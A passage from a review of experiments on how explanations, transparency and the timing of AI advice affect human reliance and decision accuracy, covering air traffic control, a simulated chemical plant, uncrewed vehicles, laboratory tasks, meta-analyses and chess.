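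The ARTIMATION project gave controllers more elaborate explanations than MAHALO had. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (2024), Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested three displays on 21 people. According to the main text, 11 were experts and 10 were students. The abstract reverses these numbers, but the results fit the main text. Most of the experts were instructors.

A genetic algorithm produced the solutions. It starts with many candidate sets of flight paths, scores them, keeps mostly the best, alters and recombines those, and repeats the process. The score depends on how long any conflict lasts, how long the paths are and how many instructions the controller must give.

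- The bare solution, which the researchers called the "black box", showed the new paths, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between aircraft.
- The heat map added the paths the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and conflicts in red.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and the last safe moment to act.

Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for up to a minute, and then drew the solution they wanted. These are some of the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

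| | Bare solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why it was generated (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why it was generated (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
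| Willingness to use the tool in future | 3.22 | 2.23 | 2.78 |

The heat map and storyboard were meant to show why the algorithm had chosen its solution, but participants felt they understood the reasons no better with them than without. In hard conflicts, average self-reported understanding was identical across the three conditions. The differences in confidence were not statistically significant.

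All 11 experts preferred the bare solution, as did six of the ten students. The experts said it was simpler and let them decide faster. It also looked most like the tools they already used, so familiarity may explain some of the preference. In brain recordings, the experts' immediate reaction to the storyboard appeared more favourable than their reaction to the bare solution, but that difference wasn't significant either.

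The storyboard came closest to a contrastive explanation because it included an alternative. But the algorithm chose that alternative, and the experts had others in mind. They said they would often move several aircraft a little to avoid delaying one flight too much, whereas the algorithm tended to move fewer aircraft. None of the displays explained this difference in goals.

Experts and students also reacted differently when the algorithm disagreed with them. Experts compared its solution with their own and assumed theirs was better until proven otherwise. One controller was reluctant to accept any solution that wasn't his own because he might not be able to recover quickly if it went wrong. Students weighed the two solutions equally and more often said that a different solution made them doubt theirs. That would put experts at more risk of under-reliance and students at more risk of over-reliance,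 though the ratings can't show whether either group chose wrongly.

Participants, like the controllers interviewed by Fennedy and colleagues, saw more use for the explanations in training and in planning tasks with less time pressure. Participants also warned that the heat map could cover important information on the radar screen.

More recent work in Britain has used simpler displays. In 2026, Procter and colleagues showed controllers two software agents working in a simulated sector. Hawk follows rules and decides one instruction at a time. Its display highlighted the aircraft it was taking into account. Falcon plans for all the aircraft together, and its display also drew the plans. The controllers valued seeing complete plans but found Falcon harder to follow.

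Even with Hawk's simpler display, the controllers could not understand why it kept steering one aircraft that a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation. They could see which aircraft Hawk was treating as relevant, so they could tell that something was wrong with its control, but not what had caused it. Their opinion of an agent also fell further each time it repeated a mistake. These findings are preliminary, and the controllers watched the agents without having to act on their advice.

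### AI support in a simulated chemical plant

Unlike controllers, plant operators may have no plan for the system to contradict, and often need help working out what has failed. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues studied this in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol (*Managing the unexpected*, 2025). Their 92 participants, in four groups of 23, were mostly chemical engineering students and had an average age of 25. The analysis covered 87 of them.

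The first group had an ordinary alarm system. The second had alarms sorted by priority, and the third also had procedures on screen instead of on paper. The fourth group also had an AI system that detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and listed the steps for recovery. The list was much shorter than the standard procedure because the system adapted it to the situation. The description of the consequences served as a brief justification for the steps.

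Participants dealt with three failures. In the easiest, the automatic control of a tank's pressure stopped working. In the next, the nitrogen supply failed and the operator had to switch to a slow backup. In the hardest, a cooling fault could have overheated the reactor while alarms filled the screen, and the operator had to keep the reactor running safely for 18 minutes.

AI support helped in the first two scenarios. Participants who had it reacted sooner, restored the pressure faster and set off fewer alarms than the third group. With the nitrogen failure, they also set the pump more accurately and avoided more of the serious consequences. In the hardest scenario, the only significant difference was that they acknowledged more alarms. The rate of outright errors did not differ significantly between the two groups in any scenario.

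Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to the data, which give different pictures of the reactor scenario:

| Estimated chance of success | Ordinary alarms | Prioritised alarms | Plus on-screen procedures | Plus AI support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

According to the Bayesian network, prioritised alarms with paper procedures worked best, and the later additions made things worse. In the regression, each addition helped a little. The groups, of about 20 people each, were too small to show which model is right. But in the direct comparison, prioritising alarms significantly reduced errors in this scenario.

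The evidence on workload is weaker. People who reported a higher workload made more errors, but the analysis does not compare workload between the groups, so it can't show whether AI support reduced it. The errors could also have raised the reported workload, since someone who is losing control of a reactor is likely to feel overworked.

The results show that a diagnosis with a short list of steps can speed up a response. They do not show whether operators would notice a wrong diagnosis, because the scenarios tested failures of the plant but not of the adviser. The fourth group received the explanation and the advice together, so their effects cannot be separated.

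### Choosing between uncrewed vehicles

Experiments on uncrewed vehicles do include wrong advice. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) asked 73 undergraduates to choose the better of two vehicles for each of 150 search missions. A map showed each vehicle's route, and the system recommended one vehicle. Each mission had one correct choice, so the researchers could score every decision as right or wrong.

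Designers of these displays often follow a model with three levels of transparency. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a first level that shows what the system intends or proposes, a second that adds its reasoning, and a third that adds the expected outcome and its uncertainty. For example, the display might recommend sending the drone instead of the boat, then add that the boat would have to go round a headland, and then that the drone should arrive in six minutes but might be delayed by wind.

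The students used the advice more accurately when the system was more transparent. Letting them choose the level of transparency brought no further gain over a fixed level. This weakens the case for the on-demand "Why?" button that some controllers wanted, although students picking a vehicle are a poor guide to how controllers would use it.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated the recommendation from the information that came with it. People decided faster and more accurately with a recommendation. The extra information improved their decisions only when there was also a recommendation, which may have given them something specific to check. The researchers had expected the information to help most without a recommendation, since people would then depend on it, and people did seem to study it more closely in that case.

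The type of information matters too. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found no such gain from displaying the system's confidence in its advice. People relied less on low-confidence advice, so they rejected more wrong recommendations (higher RSR) but also more right ones (lower RAIR).

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that most studies found transparency made people's use of advice more accurate, but some found no benefit, and in at least one people became less accurate because they agreed with the system more. The contrast with MAHALO probably has several causes. The vehicle tasks had right answers, the advice was sometimes wrong, and the participants did not have years of experience to draw on, so an explanation could reveal more errors and tell them more that they didn't already know.

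People who supervise automated road vehicles sometimes intervene when they don't need to, which is a form of under-reliance. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026) reports that a visual alert reduced these interventions. A good alert would also have to avoid reducing necessary interventions.

### When a conflict narrows attention

All these displays depend on the operator looking at them. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) describes experiments at ISAE, the French aeronautics and space institute, in which most participants did not. Participants supervised a ground robot searching for targets. When it found one, they took manual control and used its video to identify the target. At that moment the experimenters triggered a battery failure, and the robot began to drive itself back to base.

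The interface signalled the robot's return to base in three places. The battery icon turned from green to orange, the control mode blinked twice as it changed from "manual" to "supervised", and a panel displayed "Back to base". Nine of the 13 participants noticed none of these signals. Eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the video. They continued trying to identify the target, which conflicted with the robot's attempts to return.

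Attentional tunnelling is concentrating so hard on one display or task that other information goes unnoticed. People in this state tend to persist with a plan after it has stopped making sense. Tessier and Dehais report similar behaviour in flight simulators, where pilots absorbed in a conflict with the automation missed both visual and audible alarms. Operators who disagree with a system can therefore miss the explanation that would settle the disagreement, and adding another message to the side of the screen is unlikely to help.

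To solve this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 11 people in which they replaced the video the operator was watching with a message for four seconds. The message read "Battery failure, robot returning to base". Nine people immediately let the robot go. The other two said they had understood but thought there was time to finish before the battery ran out.

The message is a justification as well as an alarm because it gives the reason for the robot's behaviour. People could still disagree with it, and two weighed the reason and decided to carry on. The experiment can't separate the effect of the words from that of the interruption, and its participants were different people from those in the first experiment.

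The robot was also more than an advisory system, because it acted on its own decision. An air traffic controller would lose sight of the aircraft if the radar picture vanished for four seconds, so a designer would have to cover less of the display or move the message to where the controller is looking. With either change, the method would still give the system's message priority over the operator's view of the situation. If the robot's battery sensor had been faulty, the same message would have drawn people away from a sound plan just as effectively.

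## Laboratory experiments on the content of explanations

Unlike most simulator studies, laboratory experiments use tasks with known answers, and the researchers fix in advance how often the advice will be wrong. Most participants are students or crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks online), and their tasks involve reviews, mazes and car prices rather than air traffic.

### The standard design

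In the usual design, also used by Schemmer and colleagues, participants answer a question, see the system's advice, and answer again. Researchers randomly assign them to see the advice alone or with an explanation, so if the groups are large enough, a clear difference in how they use the advice can be attributed to the explanation. An explanation that helps people tell right advice from wrong raises relative AI reliance (RAIR) or relative self-reliance (RSR) without lowering the other.

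In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024), participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars. They studied six charts of a probe's planned descent, which showed its speed and heating among other things, and first chose whether to let it land or abort. Then they saw the computer's choice, which some groups received with a one-sentence reason, and made a final decision.

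Many well-known experiments show the advice along with the case, without first asking participants for their own answer. Researchers can still compare how often each group accepts wrong advice, but they can't calculate RAIR or RSR. However, asking for a first answer may itself change how people use the advice, and researchers have tested this separately.

### Explanations that persuade

By 2020, several experiments appeared to show that explanations improved decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI alone was more accurate in these experiments than people were, with or without its help. In one experiment, people told fake hotel reviews from real ones with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. Because the AI was so much more accurate than people working alone, they may have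 improved only because they followed it more often.

The researchers chose questions that the AI and people answered about equally well. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

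On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, better than either the person or the AI alone, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the AI's answer and confidence on any of the three tasks.

For beer reviews and logic questions, the averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes about books were easy to spot, and that people who had seen obvious mistakes learned to rely on the AI less.

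To improve the explanations, one of the researchers picked out convincing phrases by hand. For beer reviews, 70% of the participants who saw these phrases found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group's decisions were no more accurate. When participants described how they had used the AI, 42% mentioned the explanation, but only 5% said they had used it to check the AI's reasoning.

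The researchers also tried showing the evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. They still had to work out the right answer when they doubted the AI's, and they got no extra warning about its high-confidence mistakes.

### Explanations that make checking easier

The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether people catch more errors when checking takes less effort. Crowd workers had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The explanation highlighted a path to that exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

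The first experiment, with 340 people, compared suggestions with and without the highlighted path. A positive number in the table means that the path reduced over-reliance. The numbers are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model and are not percentages.

| Maze | Estimated reduction in over-reliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10 squares) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
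| Hard (50 × 50) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

Only the result for hard mazes is clearly different from zero. People can solve an easy maze almost as quickly as they can check the path, so the path saves them little effort. In a hard maze, checking whether the path crosses a wall is much quicker than searching for the exit.

Other experiments in the series varied how hard the explanation was to check and how much people earned for a right answer. Written directions ("left, up, right"), which contain the same route as the highlighted path but are much harder to follow, did not reduce over-reliance compared with giving no explanation. Raising the bonus for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents made people accept fewer wrong suggestions. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

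These results fit Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer. A path through a wall proves that the AI's route is wrong, but highlighted words in a review prove little, because the words that would change the verdict may be elsewhere in the text. The two sets of experiments therefore don't conflict, but they suggest that few real explanations will work as well as the path did.

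The blue path is also unrealistic, because a system that could detect that it had crossed a wall could have corrected its own answer. The plain highlighted path is a better model for designers because it exposes the error without the system having to detect it, much as showing the age of aircraft C's flight plan would. The maze experiments focused on over-reliance and provide little evidence on whether people rejected correct answers, although the path did raise overall accuracy in hard mazes.

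### Splitting the advice into its parts

A system that combines several kinds of data could show a separate result for each. If a used car's price looks fair based on its photographs but too high based on its specifications, the buyer might look more closely. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the November 2026 experiment in which explanations raised acceptance in general, also tested this idea.

In the experiment, 240 people with some experience of buying used cars each judged whether 16 asking prices were reasonable. They saw the AI's overall verdict with the listing, without first giving an answer of their own. Some also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, some saw written explanations, and some saw both. The AI was right 75% of the time.

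| What people saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The separate verdicts made people follow correct advice more often and override wrong advice less often. The overall gain of about two percentage points in correct decisions was not statistically significant.

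People reacted to seeing the separate verdicts only when the two agreed. Seeing this agreement raised the rate of following correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the rate of overriding wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, people behaved almost the same whether or not they could see the disagreement, although the researchers had expected the separate verdicts to help most in these cases.

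Agreement between the two verdicts did not indicate whether the AI was right, because the researchers had selected the cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts matched. Both verdicts also came from the same language model, so matching verdicts were not independent evidence. Participants seem to have shown correlation neglect, treating one source as if it were two. In a real system, disagreement between the verdicts might well predict errors, but these participants got no feedback, so they could not have learned whether it did.

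### Talking people out of correct answers

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then let them change their answer after seeing the AI's. Because they had both answers, the researchers could count how often people gave up a correct one. About half of the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had influenced the AI. The AI was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that half of its advice was wrong.

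On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. The advice therefore lowered their average score by about 0.4 out of 12.

The researchers argue that explanations contribute to this harm. In their statistical model, explanations make the AI seem more transparent. People who find it transparent consider it more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes are associated with more harmful switches. Perceived transparency is also directly associated with fewer harmful switches, but the indirect association through those two attitudes is stronger.

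The evidence for this chain is weak. The experiment randomized only who saw an explanation. It measured attitudes in a survey after the task, so people may have rated the AI highly because they had followed it a lot. The simple correlation between seeing an explanation and making harmful switches was only 0.105, or about 0.3 extra switches per person. A correlation at least this far from zero would arise by chance about one time in seven. Perceived transparency correlated almost equally with helpful switches (0.174) and harmful ones (0.173), which again suggests that people who found the AI transparent followed it more, whether or not it was right.

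### Misleading explanations

In research by Fregosi's group, misleading explanations led to worse decisions even though the recommendations were accurate. Fregosi calls this the "XAI halo effect" (XAI stands for explainable AI) in *How to Explain in XAI?* (2025), but doesn't say how much worse the decisions were.

Suppose the system correctly advises aircraft A to descend because of aircraft C, but the explanation gives a storm as the reason. The controller checks the weather, sees that the storm has passed, and cancels the descent. The controller has checked the explanation, as a designer would hope, but is worse off than with no explanation. Fok and Weld's view that faithfulness matters little therefore has a limit, because an unfaithful explanation can lead the operator to check the wrong thing.

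Confidence scores can mislead in the same way. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Fregosi reports that well-calibrated scores made people more accurate and less likely to over-rely on the advice or stick to their own answers. Badly calibrated scores led people to follow wrong advice or ignore right advice. Showing confidence brought no such gain in the experiments with uncrewed vehicles, so calibration may not be enough by itself.

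### Showing the situation instead of the reasoning

Srivastava and Feigh compared explaining the computer's choice with giving people more of the information behind it. Before the six charts, some participants saw three screens about the spacecraft's position, the weather on Mars and the entry angle. The computer was right 60% of the time and failed in certain kinds of weather.

People who had neither the extra screens nor an explanation got about 70% of their final decisions right, compared with about 80% for people who had one or both. Both aids also made people less likely to agree with the computer when it was wrong, although they still agreed with it in roughly 40% of those cases.

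People who had only the explanation changed their answer to match the computer's slightly more often. Those who saw the extra screens were less inclined to over-rely on the computer and better at identifying the conditions in which it failed. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, an earlier study of the same approach, also found less over-reliance and a better sense of when to trust the system.

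One reason may be that the screens showed the weather, which caused the computer's errors. The explanation only referred to charts that people had already seen. It was still somewhat useful, because when the computer was wrong, the cited charts were ambiguous or contradicted the computer's choice, so an attentive person could notice the mismatch.

The comparison is weaker because participants were not randomly assigned across all four groups. The data for the group with no aid and the group with only the screens came from the researchers' earlier experiments. Participants who saw the screens also had to judge whether conditions were safe, and then learned the computer's assessment, which was always correct. Some of the benefit may have come from this extra step.

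### Why people reject right advice

In the used-car experiment, anyone who always followed the AI would have been right 75% of the time, but no group averaged more than 67%. The main reason was under-reliance. People overrode the AI in 30.5% of all decisions, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those cases.

For an AI that is right three times as often as it is wrong, the break-even ratio from the theory section is 3. These participants were only 1.4 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice with the simplest display, and 1.6 times as likely with the fullest.

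People know all the reasons for their own answer but see only the system's conclusion, so they may give their own answer too much weight. Explanations should help correct this, and the evidence suggests that they do. In the used-car experiment, explanations raised the rate of following right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, highlighted words also seemed to raise relative AI reliance (RAIR). The persuasiveness of explanations, which makes over-reliance worse, can therefore help when people reject too much good advice.

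Offering an explanation doesn't always lead people to accept good advice. In an experiment that the Smith School of Business describes in *Explaining Away AI Insights*, 363 business students set a nightly price for a rental property, received advice from a person or an AI, and could ask for an explanation before choosing a final price. Following the advice always raised their expected income, so every student who rejected it was under-relying on it. Only about half asked for an explanation, and many of those who did kept their original price.

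Students were less willing to lower their price than to raise it. The researchers attributed this to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Suppose a student asks $160 and has a 50% chance of finding a guest, for an expected income of $80. Lowering the price to $130 raises the chance to 80% and the expected income to $104. A student who thinks only of the lost $30 will reject good advice to lower the price. An explanation could address this objection by comparing the two expected incomes, but not by listing market trends.

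The students were somewhat more willing to accept advice from the AI than from a person, but less likely to ask the AI for an explanation. A general dislike of machines therefore can't explain their under-reliance.

**Losing trust after an error.** According to the same article, people punish an AI's mistakes more severely than another person's. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites experiments in which a system's early mistakes made people sceptical of its later advice. Participants in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues learned after each review whether they had been right, and some described this reaction. One tried following the AI's advice on book reviews, got two wrong, and stopped. By contrast, another participant's own mistakes on beer reviews led them to follow the AI every time from then on.

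Giving up on a system after two errors is rarely justified. A system that is right 84% of the time has about a 49% chance of making at least two errors in its first ten cases, so someone who followed this rule would often abandon a fairly good system. Explanations might help if they showed that an error came from an unusual cause, such as an outdated flight plan, rather than general incompetence.

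Most of the experiments described here can't test this, because their participants never learned whether the advice had been right. Vasconcelos and colleagues withheld this feedback in the main part of their experiments because people react strongly to seeing an algorithm fail. Withholding it makes the effect of an explanation easier to measure, but removes one of the main causes of under-reliance at work.

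Signs of disagreement can also reduce reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment in which a second opinion that contradicted the AI made people rely on it less, whether or not the AI was right.

Operators can under-rely on a system by choosing not to consult it at all. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, note that operators like to choose when to use an aid but seldom choose well. In their experiment, published in *Human Factors* in 2026, participants studied ship movements with the help of a machine-learning aid. They were first required to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often, and could later decide for themselves.

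Once participants had a choice, they collected less evidence and used the aid less, but they still did better than in trials without it. Patton and colleagues conclude that a short experience of good habits can improve later decisions. The comparison with unaided trials doesn't separate the effect of that experience from the effect of having the aid. Using the aid less isn't necessarily a mistake, since some cases may be easy enough to judge without it.

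### The pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, to estimate average effects. It reports differences in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared.

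In a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people with AI did better on average than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). Neither result changed significantly when the AI explained its output or showed its confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less emphasis on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

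The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

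Some kinds of explanation may still help, because the finding about explanations is an average across all kinds. If explanations that made errors easy to spot helped and persuasive ones did harm, the two effects could cancel out. The researchers suspected that the effect of explanations depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but had too few experiments to test this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites another meta-analysis that also found no extra benefit from adding explanations to the AI's prediction.

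In a later analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. As in their earlier analysis, they found that people with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35). This time, they also found significantly larger gains over people working alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

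This result may reflect the newer systems, whose explanations are often fluent written arguments. But it comes from comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. A larger gain over people working alone also doesn't show that people became better at catching errors. In the used-car experiment, explanations raised accuracy without making people better at this.

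### Changes over repeated use

Participants in the car-price and review experiments spent about 13 to 17 minutes on the task. An operator may use the same system for years, and in that time may stop reading explanations, learn where the system tends to fail, or lose some of their own skill. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 accounted for such changes in behaviour.

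They distinguish four effects. Suppose an operator's accuracy depends on past use of the system as follows:

| | Without the system today | With the system today |
|---|---|---|
| **Has never used it before** | 80% | 88% |
| **Has used it for every earlier case** | 76% | 84% |

- The immediate effect is the change when someone uses the system for the first time. Here it is a gain of 8 percentage points.
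- The habituation effect is the difference between a regular user and a first-time user when both have the system. Here it is a loss of 4 points, perhaps because regular users check less.
- The skilling effect is the difference between a former user and someone who has never used the system when neither has it. This is also a loss of 4 points, because the regular user's own skill has declined.
- The global effect compares always having the system with never having it. It is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, and here it is a gain of 4 points.

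A short experiment would measure the 8-point gain, which is twice the lasting benefit. A longer trial could overstate the benefit in the same way if it switched the system on and off at random from case to case, because the unassisted decisions would be made by people whose own skill had already declined. In this example, it would compare 84% with 76%.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always have the system, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some lose it at different times. Researchers could test explanations the same way by giving everyone the advice and varying who sees the explanation and when. They could then learn whether operators still benefit from an explanation after seeing hundreds like it. The method assumes that the system stays the same throughout the trial, which may be hard to arrange when developers update their systems every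 few months.

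## Laboratory experiments on the timing and arrangement of advice

People can skip an explanation that arrives with the advice. Some experiments therefore vary when the advice appears, or who settles the disagreement, while keeping the explanation's content the same.

### Making people think before they see the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people usually form a general impression of the AI's competence instead of analysing each explanation, and that the mere presence of explanations can improve this impression. A cognitive forcing function is a step, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause, that interrupts this habit when a person is making a decision.

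The researchers showed 199 crowd workers photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its errors came from failing to recognise that ingredient in the photograph. The explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so an attentive person could notice that the rice, say, was missing.

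Some people saw the advice and explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence score. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- They chose an answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.
- They saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
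|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy stayed about the same. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, the averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient roughly 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing therefore seems to have increased under-reliance as well. On the complete decision, which included choosing the substitute, the fall in over-reliance from 30% to 26% was not significant. The experiment did not show that any of the three forcing designs worked better than the others.

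Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). Average trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower, but not significantly. But the more people trusted a design or wanted to use it, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. Buçinca later told Communications of the ACM, in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, that participants disliked the interventions. A designer who relied on users' preferences would therefore tend to pick an interface with which they catch fewer of the AI's errors.

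How well forcing works also depends on how much a person enjoys mental effort, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition". When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait, and from 3% to 6% among the rest, a change that could be due to chance. However, both groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient.

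Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which made people work out the rest themselves. In tasks such as finding the shortest path through a network, partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits the argument about the effort of verification, because a full explanation leaves people less to work out before they can check the answer.

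### Advice on request or after a disagreement

Buçinca and colleagues pooled their three designs, so their results give little evidence about any single one. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested two arrangements separately. People judged whether two photographs showed the same man, a task similar to checking a passport. The AI was right 92.5% of the time.

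In an experiment with 80 people, the AI's answer appeared either with the photographs or only when the person asked for it by pressing a key. People who had to ask did so in 27% of cases. Overall accuracy was about the same either way, because when people didn't ask, they avoided being misled if the AI was wrong but missed its help if it was right. When they did ask, they tended to follow the answer, probably because they were unsure, so asking didn't protect them from wrong advice.

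The next experiment, with 77 people, always showed the AI's answer, and in one condition people could also request a score for how similar the faces were. They requested it for 12% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, which suggests they had some sense of when to be suspicious. But wrong answers were so rare that the AI was still right in about 88% of the cases where they asked. People followed the AI less often after requesting the score, and did worse when its answer was right. The score was a single number with no explanation, so it gave them little basis for dropping a mistaken suspicion.

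In the last experiment, 86 people judged some pairs with the AI's answer on the screen. For other pairs, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They could then change their answers.

| Share of all decisions | Advice with the photographs | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Wrong when the AI was right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
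| Wrong, matching advice the person had seen | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Wrong, matching an AI answer the person never saw | – | 1.9% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increases under-reliance. The figures in the table suggest the opposite. When advice was delayed, mistakes made when the AI was correct fell from 5.6% to 4.0%, while mistakes that matched the AI's rose from 2.1% to 2.8%. The second figure appears to fall, to 0.9%, only if one leaves out the 1.9% in which the person and the AI made the same mistake independently. Those cases should be included because they can't be identified, and so can't be left out, when advice comes with the photographs. However, each person saw only about three wrong AI answers per condition, and the difference in overall accuracy was not significant.

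Because people answered before seeing the AI's advice, RAIR and RSR can be calculated from the published figures. People switched to the AI's answer in 59% of the disagreements where it was right (RAIR) and kept their own in 84% of those where it was wrong (RSR). They were 2.05 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. In this experiment, overriding the AI improved accuracy if that ratio was above 1.76, which is why people narrowly beat the AI's 92.5% accuracy. They were less confident when they correctly switched to the AI's answer than when they correctly kept their own.

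This arrangement works like a critiquing system that reports only that it disagrees. Here, about 98% of the answers that drew no objection were correct. In the other 2%, the person and the system made the same error, so no advice was triggered.

### Flagging the moment without naming the move

A system can also alert people to an important decision without recommending what to do. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, the AI gave what the researchers call an action signal, revealing the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it gave an attention signal, marking the same kinds of moments as critical but leaving the player to find the move. Participants also played some games without help.

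Both signals led to better play than no help. Action signals improved the immediate move more, but players then made more mistakes and took longer to decide over the following moves. They played those later moves better after attention signals. One player said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." For experts, attention signals gave more than 70% of the benefit of action signals. Novices gained less from them, presumably because knowing that a good move exists doesn't help someone who can't find it.

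Laziness may not be the whole explanation, because the best move can also lead to a position that the player doesn't know how to handle. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) compared the move preferred by a strong chess program with the move that gave a player of a given skill the best chance of winning. Twenty players took over games just after one of these moves had been made, so laziness in choosing the move couldn't affect the results. Players rated below 2,000 won significantly more often after the move suited to their skill, while the strongest players did equally well after either.

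The researchers had picked positions where they expected a large difference. In simulations from random positions, the better-suited move raised the win rate by only about 2 percentage points for weak players and 0.3 for strong ones. Even so, the result supports the argument that a controller may manage a familiar solution better than one that is best in theory.

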